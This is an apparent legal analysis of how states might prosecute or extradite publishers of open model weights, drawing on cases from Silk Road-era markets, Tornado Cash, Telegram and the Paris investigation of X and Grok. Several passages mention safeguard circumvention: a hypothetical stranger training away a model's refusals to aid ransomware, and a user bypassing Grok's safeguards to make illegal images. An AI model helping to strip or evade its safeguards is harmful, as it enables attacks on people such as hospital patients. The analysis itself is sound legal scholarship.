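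The FBI considered AlphaBay about ten times as large as Silk Road. Its Canadian founder, Alexandre Cazes, ran it from Bangkok, although some of his staff worked in the United States. In June 2017 a federal grand jury in California indicted him on 16 counts, including racketeering, drug distribution, identity theft and money laundering. Undercover agents had ordered drugs and other contraband from the site's sellers, which helped tie the case to California. Thai police arrested Cazes on 5 July after officers drove a car into his front gate to draw him away from his unlocked laptop. He died in a Bangkok cell a week later, apparently by suicide, and was never tried. American prosecutors then sued for his houses, cars and cryptocurrency.

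Undercover purchases also helped to convict Roman Sterlingov, a Russian and Swedish citizen, of running Bitcoin Fog, a "mixer" that pooled customers' coins and paid out different ones to make them hard to trace. Sterlingov denied being its operator. American agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport in 2021, and a jury in Washington, D.C., convicted him in 2024. On appeal he argued that the case did not belong in Washington, where an agent had sent money through the service. The appeals court found a sufficient link to the city and upheld the conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

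An agent in D could download Lin's weights just as easily, but would receive a general-purpose file that D's law may not forbid. The download also would not be evidence of Lin's part in the stranger's attack.

### Encrypted phones

Phantom Secure, a company near Vancouver, sold BlackBerry phones from which technicians had removed the camera, microphone and location tracking. Customers paid thousands of dollars for a six-month subscription to its encrypted email, and new customers needed a recommendation from an existing one. The product was legal in itself, but the service that came with it tied the company's head, Vincent Ramos, to drug trafficking. The company remotely erased a phone at the request of undercover officers who said its owner, an associate of theirs, was in custody. Ramos also told agents posing as traffickers that he had made the phones for their kind of business.

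American agents arrested Ramos in Washington State in March 2018. He pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy, admitted that his phones had helped traffickers move at least 450 kilograms of cocaine, and received nine years in prison.

Prosecutors in San Diego brought a similar case in March 2021 against Sky Global, another Vancouver company, whose phones had tens of thousands of users. They alleged that its chief executive, Jean-François Eap, and a distributor, Thomas Herdman, knowingly sold phones to traffickers and avoided learning about their customers. By then, police in Belgium, the Netherlands and France had read a huge number of messages sent on the phones. Eap denied the charges and did not surrender to the American court. Spanish police arrested Herdman in June 2021, and he went into French rather than American custody.

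Sky Global allegedly avoided knowledge in a way that resembles wilful blindness, which American courts treat as knowledge. In both cases, however, the companies allegedly sought out criminal customers and had a continuing relationship with them. A publisher who ignores a million anonymous downloads has avoided much less knowledge. Lin had no particular customer to ask.

### How Tornado Cash worked

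Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched Tornado Cash, a mixer for Ethereum, in 2019. Ethereum is a blockchain that can record payments and run programs called smart contracts. Unlike Bitcoin Fog, Tornado Cash had no operator who took possession of the coins.

1. A user sent a fixed sum, such as 10 ether, to a smart contract that served as a pool. The user's computer generated a secret and sent a scrambled form of it with the deposit.
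2. The user waited while other people deposited the same sum.
3. From a new account, the user submitted a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. It proved that the user knew the secret behind one of the deposits, but not which one.
4. The pool paid 10 ether to the new account and recorded a code that prevented anyone from using the same secret twice.

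The new account usually had no ether to pay Ethereum's transaction charge. Businesses called relayers could submit the withdrawal for the user and keep a fee.

In May 2020, after more than 1,100 volunteers had contributed to the cryptographic setup, Tornado Cash's developers gave up their power to alter its main pools, which from then on accepted deposits and made payments without anyone's approval. But most customers used a website that the developers maintained, and holders of a token called TORN could vote on changes to the rest of the system. The developers and early backers received 30% of the tokens. From 2022, relayers had to hold TORN to appear on the website's list, which made the token more valuable.

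| Part of Tornado Cash | Could its authors change it in 2022? | Nearest equivalent in Lin's release |
|---|---|---|
| Main pools | No | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Website | Yes | The download page in B |
| List of relayers | Yes, with the token holders' votes | None |
| New versions | Yes | A later model |

In April 2022 the developers added a filter that stopped accounts under American sanctions from using the website. Hackers could avoid it by first moving their coins to another account or by contacting the pools directly. Prosecutors treated the filter as a token measure, while the defence argued that the developers could do no more. Lin would face the same argument over the model's refusals, which the stranger removed through further training.

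### Pertsev's conviction

Dutch police arrested Pertsev, a Russian living in the Netherlands, in August 2022. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion in stolen cryptocurrency and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He had not handled any of the money, and the thieves had made the transactions themselves. But the judges treated him as a launderer rather than an accomplice, because the system did what he and his partners had designed it to do. The Dutch version of the conscious-risk standard required only that he knew of and accepted a considerable chance that criminals would use the system.

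His lawyers said that nobody could stop the pools. The court answered that the developers had chosen this design and could have built in a way to act against abuse. That argument would be dangerous for publishers of weights, who also choose an irreversible release when they could have sold access through their own servers. But the Dutch court was dealing with a system that hid the origin of money each time someone used it. What a language model does depends on the task a user gives it, and most tasks are lawful.

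Pertsev appealed. In February 2025 he left custody with an electronic tag so that he could prepare his case.

### The Storm verdict

Agents arrested Storm, an American citizen living in Washington State, in August 2023. Semenov, a Russian, remained at large, and the Treasury sanctioned him. Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected Storm's argument that the charges punished him for writing code. She held that prosecutors were targeting the business and that a person can transmit money without controlling it.

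The jury returned a partial verdict on 6 August 2025, after a trial of about three weeks in New York.

| Count | What Storm had allegedly agreed to do | Maximum sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Money laundering conspiracy | Carry out transactions that hid the proceeds of crime | 20 years | No verdict |
| 2. Conspiracy to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business | Transmit funds that he knew came from crime or would support it | 5 years | Guilty |
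| 3. Sanctions conspiracy | Help North Korea's Lazarus hacking group to evade American sanctions | 20 years | No verdict |

Count 2 originally also covered the business's failure to register with the Treasury. Prosecutors dropped that part in May 2025, after the deputy attorney general told them to stop pursuing mixers for their users' acts or for unwitting regulatory breaches. The jury therefore convicted Storm based on what he knew about the money. Prosecutors had shown that hacking victims wrote to the developers for help, and that the developers kept running the website and earned millions of dollars from TORN.

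Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors asked for a second trial on the two undecided counts.

A hung jury sets no precedent, and jurors do not give reasons. Still, the verdict fits the pattern of the file-sharing cases, in which running a service counted for more than writing the software. Prosecutors built much of their case around the website, the relayers and the token, although a determined criminal could have used the pools alone. Lin's release has no equivalent for most of these. The conviction is also a poor model for charging Lin because it depends on a law about moving money, and no comparable law covers the business of supplying a general-purpose tool.

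### Van Loon and unchangeable code

The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash itself in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use any of the listed contracts. Joseph Van Loon and five other users sued. The statute behind the sanctions lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, so the case depended on whether a program that nobody can change is property.

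In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit held in November 2024 that Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools were not property. An owner can exclude others from property, but nobody, including the developers, could stop anyone from using the pools. The court also held that the pools were not contracts, because a contract needs two parties, or services, because nobody performed any work when they ran. It accepted that the statute might leave a gap and told the government to take the matter to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and in April a Texas judge permanently barred it from restoring them.

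The *Van Loon* ruling concerned only the pools that no one could alter. It did not protect the pools' developers, as Storm's conviction nine months later confirmed. Open weights resemble the pools in that the publisher cannot stop anyone from running copies of them. But weights are a file, often licensed in the developer's name, and a court might find that the developer still has a property interest in them. If the United States imposed similar sanctions on Moonshot, American users of Kimi K3.1 Pro could cite *Van Loon* with some hope of success, but the ruling would not protect Moonshot's employees or bank accounts.

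### Samourai Wallet and the Justice Department's statement

Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill developed Samourai Wallet, a phone app for storing and sending bitcoin. Customers kept their own keys, so the company never held their money. But its server arranged group transactions that mixed several customers' coins, and the company charged a fee for this.

In April 2024 American agents arrested Rodriguez in Pennsylvania, and the same day Portuguese police arrested Hill, an American living in Lisbon. Hill appeared in a New York court that July. His nationality, Rodriguez's work in Pennsylvania and the app's American customers made jurisdiction much easier to establish than it would be for Lin. American investigators seized the app's website and, with Iceland's help, its servers, which ended the mixing. Customers could still use the app to send ordinary payments.

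Both men pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run a business that transmitted criminal proceeds, and prosecutors dropped the more serious laundering charge. Rodriguez was sentenced to five years in prison and Hill to four. The evidence of intent was strong. Rodriguez had described mixing in a private message as "money laundering for bitcoin", and Hill had recommended the product on a darknet forum to someone who wanted to launder criminal money. This is the kind of active encouragement that *Grokster* requires. The prosecutors' legal position was weaker, because staff at the Treasury's financial crime bureau had told them in 2023 that a business without custody of the coins probably did not need a licence.

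Between the pleas and the sentences, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency conference in Wyoming that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He promised that the department would not approve new charges of transmitting criminal funds in cases where the software was truly decentralised, only automated transactions between users, and gave nobody else control of their assets.

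A publisher of weights would meet those conditions almost by definition. But the promise covers only one offence and binds no court, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also has no effect on D's prosecutors. Lin could quote the first sentence to a jury, but "without ill-intent" leaves open the main question about Lin's mental state.

### Telegram

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, at Le Bourget airport outside Paris on 24 August 2024. Durov was born in Russia, lives mainly in Dubai and also has French citizenship. According to the Paris Public Prosecutor's Office (2024), a judicial investigation against an unnamed person had begun on 8 July. Four days after the arrest, investigating judges placed Durov under formal investigation, a French procedure for suspects against whom there is serious or consistent evidence. It does not necessarily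 lead to a trial.

Most of the listed offences are complicity in crimes by Telegram's users, including drug dealing, fraud and the distribution of child abuse images. Others concern Telegram's own conduct, such as refusing to give the authorities information they had lawfully demanded. Telegram is linked to its users' crimes because it stored most of the messages, could delete channels and could identify some users, but allegedly did little when the police asked.

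Three of the offences concern cryptology. France requires anyone who supplies or imports certain encryption tools, or provides a confidentiality service, to declare this to the government first. Failing to declare a tool carries up to one year in prison, and failing to declare a service up to two. Companies routinely file these declarations, and judges seldom make much use of the offence by itself. It is still the existing offence most like a licensing offence for models, because prosecutors need not prove that any customer committed a crime. If D required a similar declaration for advanced models, its main difficulty would be showing that a person who uploads a file in A supplies it in D.

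Telegram could respond to the investigation in ways that a publisher of weights could not. Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025) reports that Durov promised better moderation, that French officials noticed improved cooperation after his arrest, and that his lawyers had asked the Paris appeal court to throw out the case. Investigators lifted the last restrictions on his travel in November 2025 (Bloomberg's *Telegram CEO’s French Travel Ban Fully Lifted By Investigators* (2025)). They questioned him for the fourth time in July 2026, almost two years after his arrest (Vedomosti's *Дурова в четвертый раз допросили в Париже по делу 2024 года* (2026)).

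That same month Russia issued an international wanted notice for Durov. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Le patron de Telegram désormais en ligne de mire du gouvernement russe* that the FSB, Russia's security service, accuses him of complicity in terrorism because Telegram allegedly failed to remove a dating bot. Two governments are therefore pursuing Durov over content his company left online. A publisher of weights could face similar claims from two governments, but could not satisfy either by deleting anything.

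### X and Grok

The Paris prosecutors who began the Telegram case are also investigating Elon Musk's social network X and its built-in chatbot Grok, made by xAI. This is the closest of the cases to AI, although it concerns a hosted model. The investigation began with two complaints in January 2025, from a member of parliament and a senior official, about the possible use of X's algorithm for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris (2025)). Prosecutors later added Grok after it produced Holocaust-denying posts and sexual images of real people, including children.

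On 3 February 2026 police searched X's French offices. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, describing them as the platform's de facto and legal managers at the time of the events (Parquet de Paris (2026)). Three days before the scheduled interviews, the US Justice Department sent France a letter refusing to assist the investigation and accusing France of trying to regulate "a public square" contrary to the First Amendment (quoted in Uren (2026)). Neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended.

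On 6 May prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges. The release by Beccuau (2026), the Paris prosecutor, lists nine offences, two of which plainly concern generated content. One is publishing algorithm-generated sexual content of a person who did not consent. The other is Holocaust denial "facilitated" by Grok. The list also includes complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images. Prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explained that if they ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect. The judges had apparently not taken that step by late August, when Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was calling for it in a forthcoming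 book.

Uren thinks Musk was never at much risk of being arrested as Durov was, partly because Durov is a French citizen and Musk has the American government behind him. The American government's support clearly matters, but citizenship probably matters less. The practical difference was that Durov flew to Paris, where police could have arrested a foreigner on the same warrant.

The accusations about Grok depend on xAI and X having generated and displayed the material themselves. Grok replied in public under its own account, and the companies could change its behaviour at any time. In January 2026 they limited public image generation to paying customers, which France's AI ambassador called a "scam" (Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026)). In July xAI sued a customer for allegedly bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images (Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec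 Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026)). A publisher of weights could rarely bring such a suit, because it would not know who had made the images or whether anyone had.

xAI has also released the weights of two older versions of Grok, and none of the nine offences refers to those releases. The prosecutor's stated aim was to make platforms comply with the law in France. That aim makes sense for Grok as X runs it, but a court order to xAI would not change a copy on somebody's computer.

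### What a weight release shares with a hosted service

Nearly every defendant in these cases could do something about a crime after learning of it. Ulbricht could have banned a seller, Durov could delete a channel, and even Storm could change the website. Lin had no such control because the model ran on hardware that the stranger owned or rented.

| Feature | Hosted service | Weight release |
|---|---|---|
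| Runs on the operator's machines | Yes | No |
| Operator can see requests | Usually | No |
| Operator can cut off a customer | Yes | No |
| Operator can repair a fault for everyone | Yes | No, only publish a corrected version |
| Updates | Continuous | If the publisher releases later versions |
| Paid access | Often | If the publisher also sells access or licences |
| Support | Often | If the publisher answers users' questions |

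A publisher can come closer to these defendants on the last three rows. Each new version is a new decision to publish, as it was for Kaneko. A company that uploads one model and stops is therefore in a better position than one that releases a stronger model every few months while reports of misuse accumulate, even if the second company takes the same care with each release.

Some companies, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, publish weights and also sell access to models on their own servers. Such a company may learn from its logs how criminals use the model. It can block those customers, but prosecutors could also use the logs to prove what it knew when it released its next weights. Having paying customers in a foreign state also gives that state more ways to enforce its law against the company, which may have an office, contracts and a bank account there.

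Technical support creates the most direct link between a publisher and a particular crime. General documentation is harmless, and so is helping a stranger install the model on an ordinary computer. But publishers often answer questions on public forums, where users sometimes reveal criminal plans. If the stranger had written that the model kept refusing to encrypt a hospital's files, and Lin had explained how to train the refusal away, D's prosecutors could charge Lin much as American prosecutors charged Ramos, and it would be no defence that the weights were free and public.

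## Arrest, extradition and the measures used when they fail

American prosecutors could bring Vincent Ramos of Phantom Secure before a judge because he had travelled to Washington State. If he had stayed in Canada, they would have had to ask Canada to extradite him. State D would likewise need State A to hand over Lin, because even a valid claim of jurisdiction does not let D's police make arrests there. In 1960 Israeli agents seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina, and the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation. Few governments would risk a similar operation over a software upload, so D would begin by requesting extradition.

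### The stages of an extradition

No general rule of international law obliges a state to hand over a suspect, so D normally needs a treaty with A. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries but none with China or Russia. Where no extradition treaty exists, parties to the Budapest Convention may treat it as one for the offences it covers. Those offences include complicity in the attack on the hospital's computers, but not homicide or an unlicensed release.

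A judge in A would check D's request against the treaty and A's own law, without deciding whether Lin was guilty. American judges require probable cause. When the United States makes the request, British judges require only information that would justify an arrest. Lin's best argument, that prosecutors cannot prove the required mental state, would therefore mostly have to wait for the trial in D.

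A request to extradite someone over a lawful release should fail the double criminality test. Judges applying the test usually compare the conduct, not the names of the offences. In 2008 the House of Lords refused to extradite Ian Norris, a British businessman, to the United States for price-fixing, because price-fixing alone had not been a crime in England at the time. But the United States also accused Norris of obstructing the investigation, which was a crime in both countries. Britain extradited him on those charges in 2010, and an American court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. If Lin deleted the model's test results after hearing about the hospital, D might get Lin extradited for the deletion.

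The European Convention on Extradition of 1957 also lets a state refuse a request if its own law regards the offence as committed partly on its territory, which would cover an upload from A. Britain added a similar protection in 2013, after several disputed American requests. The High Court relied on it in 2018 when it refused to extradite Lauri Love, whom American prosecutors accused of hacking government computers from his home in England. The court also relied on the risk to his health.

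Lin would have less protection inside the European Union. Courts there surrender suspects to one another under a simplified warrant and do not check double criminality for 32 categories of crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the requesting state. One category is "computer-related crime", and the requesting state's law decides what falls under it. If A and D were both members and D classified unlicensed releases as computer crimes, A's courts might have to surrender Lin even though the release was lawful in A. They could still refuse because Lin had acted on A's territory, if A's legislature had adopted that optional ground.

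Most extradition treaties exclude political offences such as treason and espionage. This gives D a reason not to present the release as an attack on its national security. That claim would support jurisdiction under the protective principle, but it would also help Lin's lawyers resist extradition. Human rights law also limits extradition. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not send a German student to Virginia to face years on death row. Britain surrendered him only after American officials ruled out a capital charge. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the same court blocked Poland from extraditing a Taiwanese man to China, where he was wanted for telephone fraud, because of reports of widespread torture in Chinese detention.

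Many states, including France, Brazil, China and Russia, do not extradite their own citizens. Germany extradites its citizens only to other EU members and international courts. Britain, Australia and the United States do extradite theirs. A treaty may require a state that refuses because of nationality to submit the case to its own prosecutors, but they could not prosecute Lin if the release was legal in A.

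If the judge approves the request, a minister usually makes the final decision. Under a rule called specialty, D may then try the person only on the charges that A has accepted. In *United States v. Rauscher* (1886), Britain had surrendered a ship's officer to the United States for murder, but an American jury convicted him of cruelly punishing a sailor. The Supreme Court held that he could not lawfully be tried on that charge. If A surrendered Lin only for complicity in the ransomware attack, D could not add a homicide charge unless A consented or Lin stayed in D after having a chance to leave.

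### Griffiths, O'Dwyer and Dotcom

Hew Griffiths, a British citizen who had lived in Australia since childhood, helped lead DrinkOrDie, a group that removed copy protection from software and shared the software online. He had never been to the United States when a federal grand jury in Virginia indicted him in March 2003. An Australian magistrate refused extradition the following year, but the Federal Court reversed that ruling, and its full bench upheld the reversal in March 2005. The deciding issue was double criminality, which Australian law tests by supposing that equivalent acts had taken place in Australia, so it did not help Griffiths that he had worked from a house in New South Wales. He reached Virginia in February 2007, pleaded guilty and received 51 months in prison, with credit for the roughly three years he had already spent in Australian custody.

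Richard O'Dwyer, a student in Sheffield, ran TVShack, a website of links to films and television programmes. American officials seized its domain name in June 2010 and later requested his extradition. In January 2012 a London judge found that the conduct would also be a crime in England. An earlier English ruling had favoured the operators of a similar site, but the judge held that it did not apply because O'Dwyer had controlled who could post links. The home secretary approved the extradition in March. It never took place because O'Dwyer reached an agreement with American prosecutors in November. He flew to New York, promised not to infringe copyright again and paid £20,000.

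New Zealand police arrested Kim Dotcom near Auckland on 20 January 2012. Dotcom, a German and Finnish citizen, had founded Megaupload, a file-storage service that rented many of its servers in Virginia, and American prosecutors charged him with copyright infringement, racketeering, fraud and money laundering. In November 2020 New Zealand's Supreme Court held that he was eligible for extradition on every type of charge except money laundering, after finding that New Zealand law also punished the alleged copyright offences. The justice minister signed the surrender order in August 2024. In September 2025 the High Court dismissed Dotcom's challenge to the order, and his lawyers said they would appeal. Two of his colleagues pleaded guilty in New Zealand, and in return the United States dropped its request to extradite them. A New Zealand judge sentenced each to about two and a half years in prison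 in 2023.

In all three cases the judges found that the requested state punished the same conduct, but that finding would not necessarily follow for a general-purpose release such as Lin's. It is more worrying for Lin that, once double criminality was settled, having worked abroad helped none of the men. The proceedings were also a heavy burden without any trial. Griffiths spent longer in custody waiting for extradition than most software offenders spend in prison.

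### Arrest during travel

People may lose the protection of their home country's law when they travel abroad. Dmitry Sklyarov wrote ElcomSoft's e-book program in Moscow, and the United States could not have extradited him from there. In July 2001 he described the work at Def Con, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, and FBI agents arrested him as he was about to leave. Adobe, whose books the program unlocked, had complained to the FBI, but after protests it called for his release a week after the arrest. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail and could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to drop his charges in exchange for his testimony in the ElcomSoft case. Russia's foreign ministry warned the country's programmers about travel to the United States.

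Police sometimes lure suspects to a country where they can be arrested. Before the ruling on jurisdiction over Aleksey Ivanov, FBI agents had invented a security company called Invita and invited him and his partner, Vasily Gorshkov, to Seattle for job interviews in November 2000. The men demonstrated their skills on computers that secretly recorded their passwords. The agents used these to copy files from machines in Russia without asking the Russian authorities, and a federal judge admitted the files as evidence. Russia's security service later opened a criminal case against one of the agents. Gorshkov was sentenced to three years in prison.

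American courts rarely ask how a defendant reached them. In *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed the trial of a Mexican doctor whom kidnappers had brought across the border at American agents' request. English courts have taken the opposite view since *Ex parte Bennett* (1993), and will stop a trial if the authorities deliberately evaded extradition law. Tricking someone into boarding a plane is less serious than kidnapping them, but a state might still object if it happens on its territory. The US Justice Department requires its prosecutors to get approval before they try it.

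The best-known arrest in transit is that of Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei. Canadian officers detained her at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018, as she changed planes on her way to Mexico. American prosecutors accused her of lying to the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that Canada had no matching sanctions against Iran, so the alleged conduct was not a crime there. Justice Heather Holmes rejected this argument in May 2020. She held that lying to a bank in a way that puts it at risk is fraud in Canada, and that the American sanctions only explained why HSBC was at risk. Meng spent nearly three years on bail in Vancouver and flew home in September 2021 after a settlement with the prosecutors.

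The ruling suggests that D might satisfy double criminality in Lin's case by describing the events as helping to damage a hospital's computers, which nearly every country punishes. A request based on "releasing a dangerous model" would fail in a country that allows such releases.

Such arrests remain routine for ordinary crime. In October 2026 a Chinese national, Zheng Zhao, appeared in a California court after the Netherlands extradited him over an investment fraud allegedly run from Cambodia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026). Neither his nationality nor the scheme's location prevented his extradition once he was in Dutch custody.

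### China's limits on travel by AI researchers

In early 2025 Chinese officials told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Taipei Times (2025) summarised. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, and that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips, as they believed it had done with Meng. GZERO Media (2025) described these as warnings from officials in China's technology hubs rather than a formal ban. People who did travel had to report on their contacts when they returned, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

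In March 2026 Chinese authorities barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country during a review of its sale to Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In May Bloomberg reported limits on overseas travel by top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, attributed these limits to the protection of trade secrets. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the system an informal exit ban without judicial review, and expects it to become harder to enforce as it spreads from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers.

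China has also added new grounds for exit bans to its regulations. DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* lists illegal activity overseas that endangers national security or interests as one of them. None of these measures was a response to a foreign prosecution over model weights, but they make one less likely to succeed, because a researcher who cannot leave China cannot be arrested while changing planes in a country such as Canada.

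### Trial without the accused

Some legal systems would let D try Lin without Lin present. France can convict an absent defendant, who may demand a new trial if later arrested. The European Court of Human Rights accepts trials without the accused if the accused knew about the case and chose to stay away, or can get a new hearing. American courts may not begin a felony trial without the defendant, as the Supreme Court held in *Crosby v. United States* (1993).

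An Italian case shows the limits of such a verdict. In November 2009 a Milan court convicted 23 Americans in absentia, nearly all of them CIA officers, of abducting an Egyptian cleric from a Milan street. In 2013 police in Panama detained one of the officers, Robert Seldon Lady, but within days Panama let him fly to the United States instead of sending him to Italy. A conviction of Lin in D would similarly limit where Lin could live and travel, and D could probably collect a fine from any property Lin owned there. The conviction might also make extradition harder, since many states surrender a person convicted in absentia only if the requesting state guarantees a retrial.

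### Charges without an arrest

Prosecutors can also announce charges against someone they cannot yet arrest. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies, with no realistic prospect of arresting them. Such an indictment lets prosecutors publish their evidence and warn the accused against travel. It also takes few resources, which makes it tempting in cases that prosecutors might lose at trial.

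A company cannot be arrested, but its absence hinders a prosecution less than an individual's does. Since 2016, American rules have allowed prosecutors to serve a summons on a foreign company abroad by any means that gives it notice. A company that ignores the summons still risks losing its American assets and customers, whereas an individual like Lin would mainly lose the freedom to travel.

### Sanctions and the Entity List

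Financial sanctions need no trial. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and freeze the property of foreigners whom the Treasury names. Americans may not do business with them, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Foreign banks often close the accounts of those sanctioned to keep their own access to dollars.

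The act would be poorly suited to restricting open weights themselves. Since 1988 it has barred the president from using it to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A publisher could argue that model weights are also informational materials, but no court has decided the question. The exception would not stop the government from freezing the publisher's bank account.

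An Entity List designation is narrower because it does not freeze the company's money. In November 2026 the Commerce Department listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, most of them connected with the data-centre operator Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, and notes that the rule does not state that they had done so. Exporters would need a licence to supply them with any item covered by American rules, and officials would presume against granting it. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that one of the seven is an Alibaba subsidiary.

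### The distillation accusations of 2026

The American government has threatened Chinese publishers of open weights with all of these measures, though over how they trained their models rather than over releasing them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude model through 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Defense One (2026) reported. OpenAI complained to members of a House committee about DeepSeek the same month. In April the White House accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation in a memorandum that named no company.

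A House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would give the executive 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would create a public list of them. Officials would then vote on adding each company to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze its assets. The article favours sanctions and sees this discretion as useful for bargaining, because companies that stopped could avoid punishment.

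The accusations became more specific on 22 July, a few days after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He said it had used an internal platform that switched between access methods to escape detection. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that the model's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to the Reuters reporter Baptista. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the administration was defending open-weight models at the same time.

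Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, points out that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot would have had time. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not think that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Ball's remark deserves some weight because his employer would have gained from the opposite conclusion, but it does not rule out that Moonshot did some distillation.

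A joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency on 8 September named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The advisory also alleged that DeepSeek had used outputs from versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok as training data. Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026).

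China's Ministry of Commerce defended the companies in a July statement, calling the accusations baseless, saying that American companies had distilled Chinese models, and citing nearly 200 American startups that had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models (translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, the ministry again rejected the claims and warned of retaliation (MLex, *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

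The table sets out what had become of each measure by late November 2026.

| Measure | Against whom | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges over distillation | Chinese developers | None reported |
| Financial sanctions | Chinese developers | Threatened in July; none reported |
| Entity List | DeepSeek | A committee had approved the listing in 2025, but the administration held off |
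| Entity List | Moonshot | Threatened in July; no listing reported |
| Entity List | Megaspeed and related firms | Listed in November over chips |
| Licences for overseas computing power | Chinese companies using advanced US chips in foreign data centres | In force since 19 November |

The computing rule seems to have had more effect than the threats. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carried a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Z.ai had missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters. One source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, and said the new rule could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expected to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it lost all overseas computing power. But Z.ai released a smaller model,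 GLM-5.4, that week. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, found that Chinese institutions were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

No American statute makes distillation a crime by name, and companies commonly use the technique. Prosecutors would have to base charges of wire fraud or theft of trade secrets on the methods used, such as fraudulent accounts. The trade-secrets law covers conduct abroad if an act in furtherance of the crime took place in the United States. Queries to an American company's servers might qualify, which would give prosecutors a firmer basis for jurisdiction than a foreign upload. But it would be difficult to show that answers the company sells to millions of customers are secret. An indictment also would not remove the published weights from circulation.

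### Orders to hosts and cloud providers

A government that cannot reach the publisher can turn to the companies that store and run the model. D could order the site in B to remove Lin's page, and a host with staff or income in D would probably comply, though it is less certain that it would remove the page worldwide. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to remove a company's websites from Google's search results in every country. Within months, a federal judge in California declared the order unenforceable in the United States.

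American authorities have an advantage because so many hosts are American. They could seize O'Dwyer's domain name in his absence because the registry for .com and .net addresses is in Virginia. In early 2011 they also seized the addresses of Rojadirecta, a Spanish site that linked to sports broadcasts, although Spanish courts had found the site lawful. The site moved to other addresses, and the government returned the original ones in August 2012 and dropped the case.

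Hosts may also remove more than the law requires. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, the code-sharing site GitHub took down the project's source code and closed its developers' accounts. The Treasury explained the next month that Americans could still copy and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it. A company that has thousands of models to review and faces the threat of a prison term has little reason to defend one foreign uploader.

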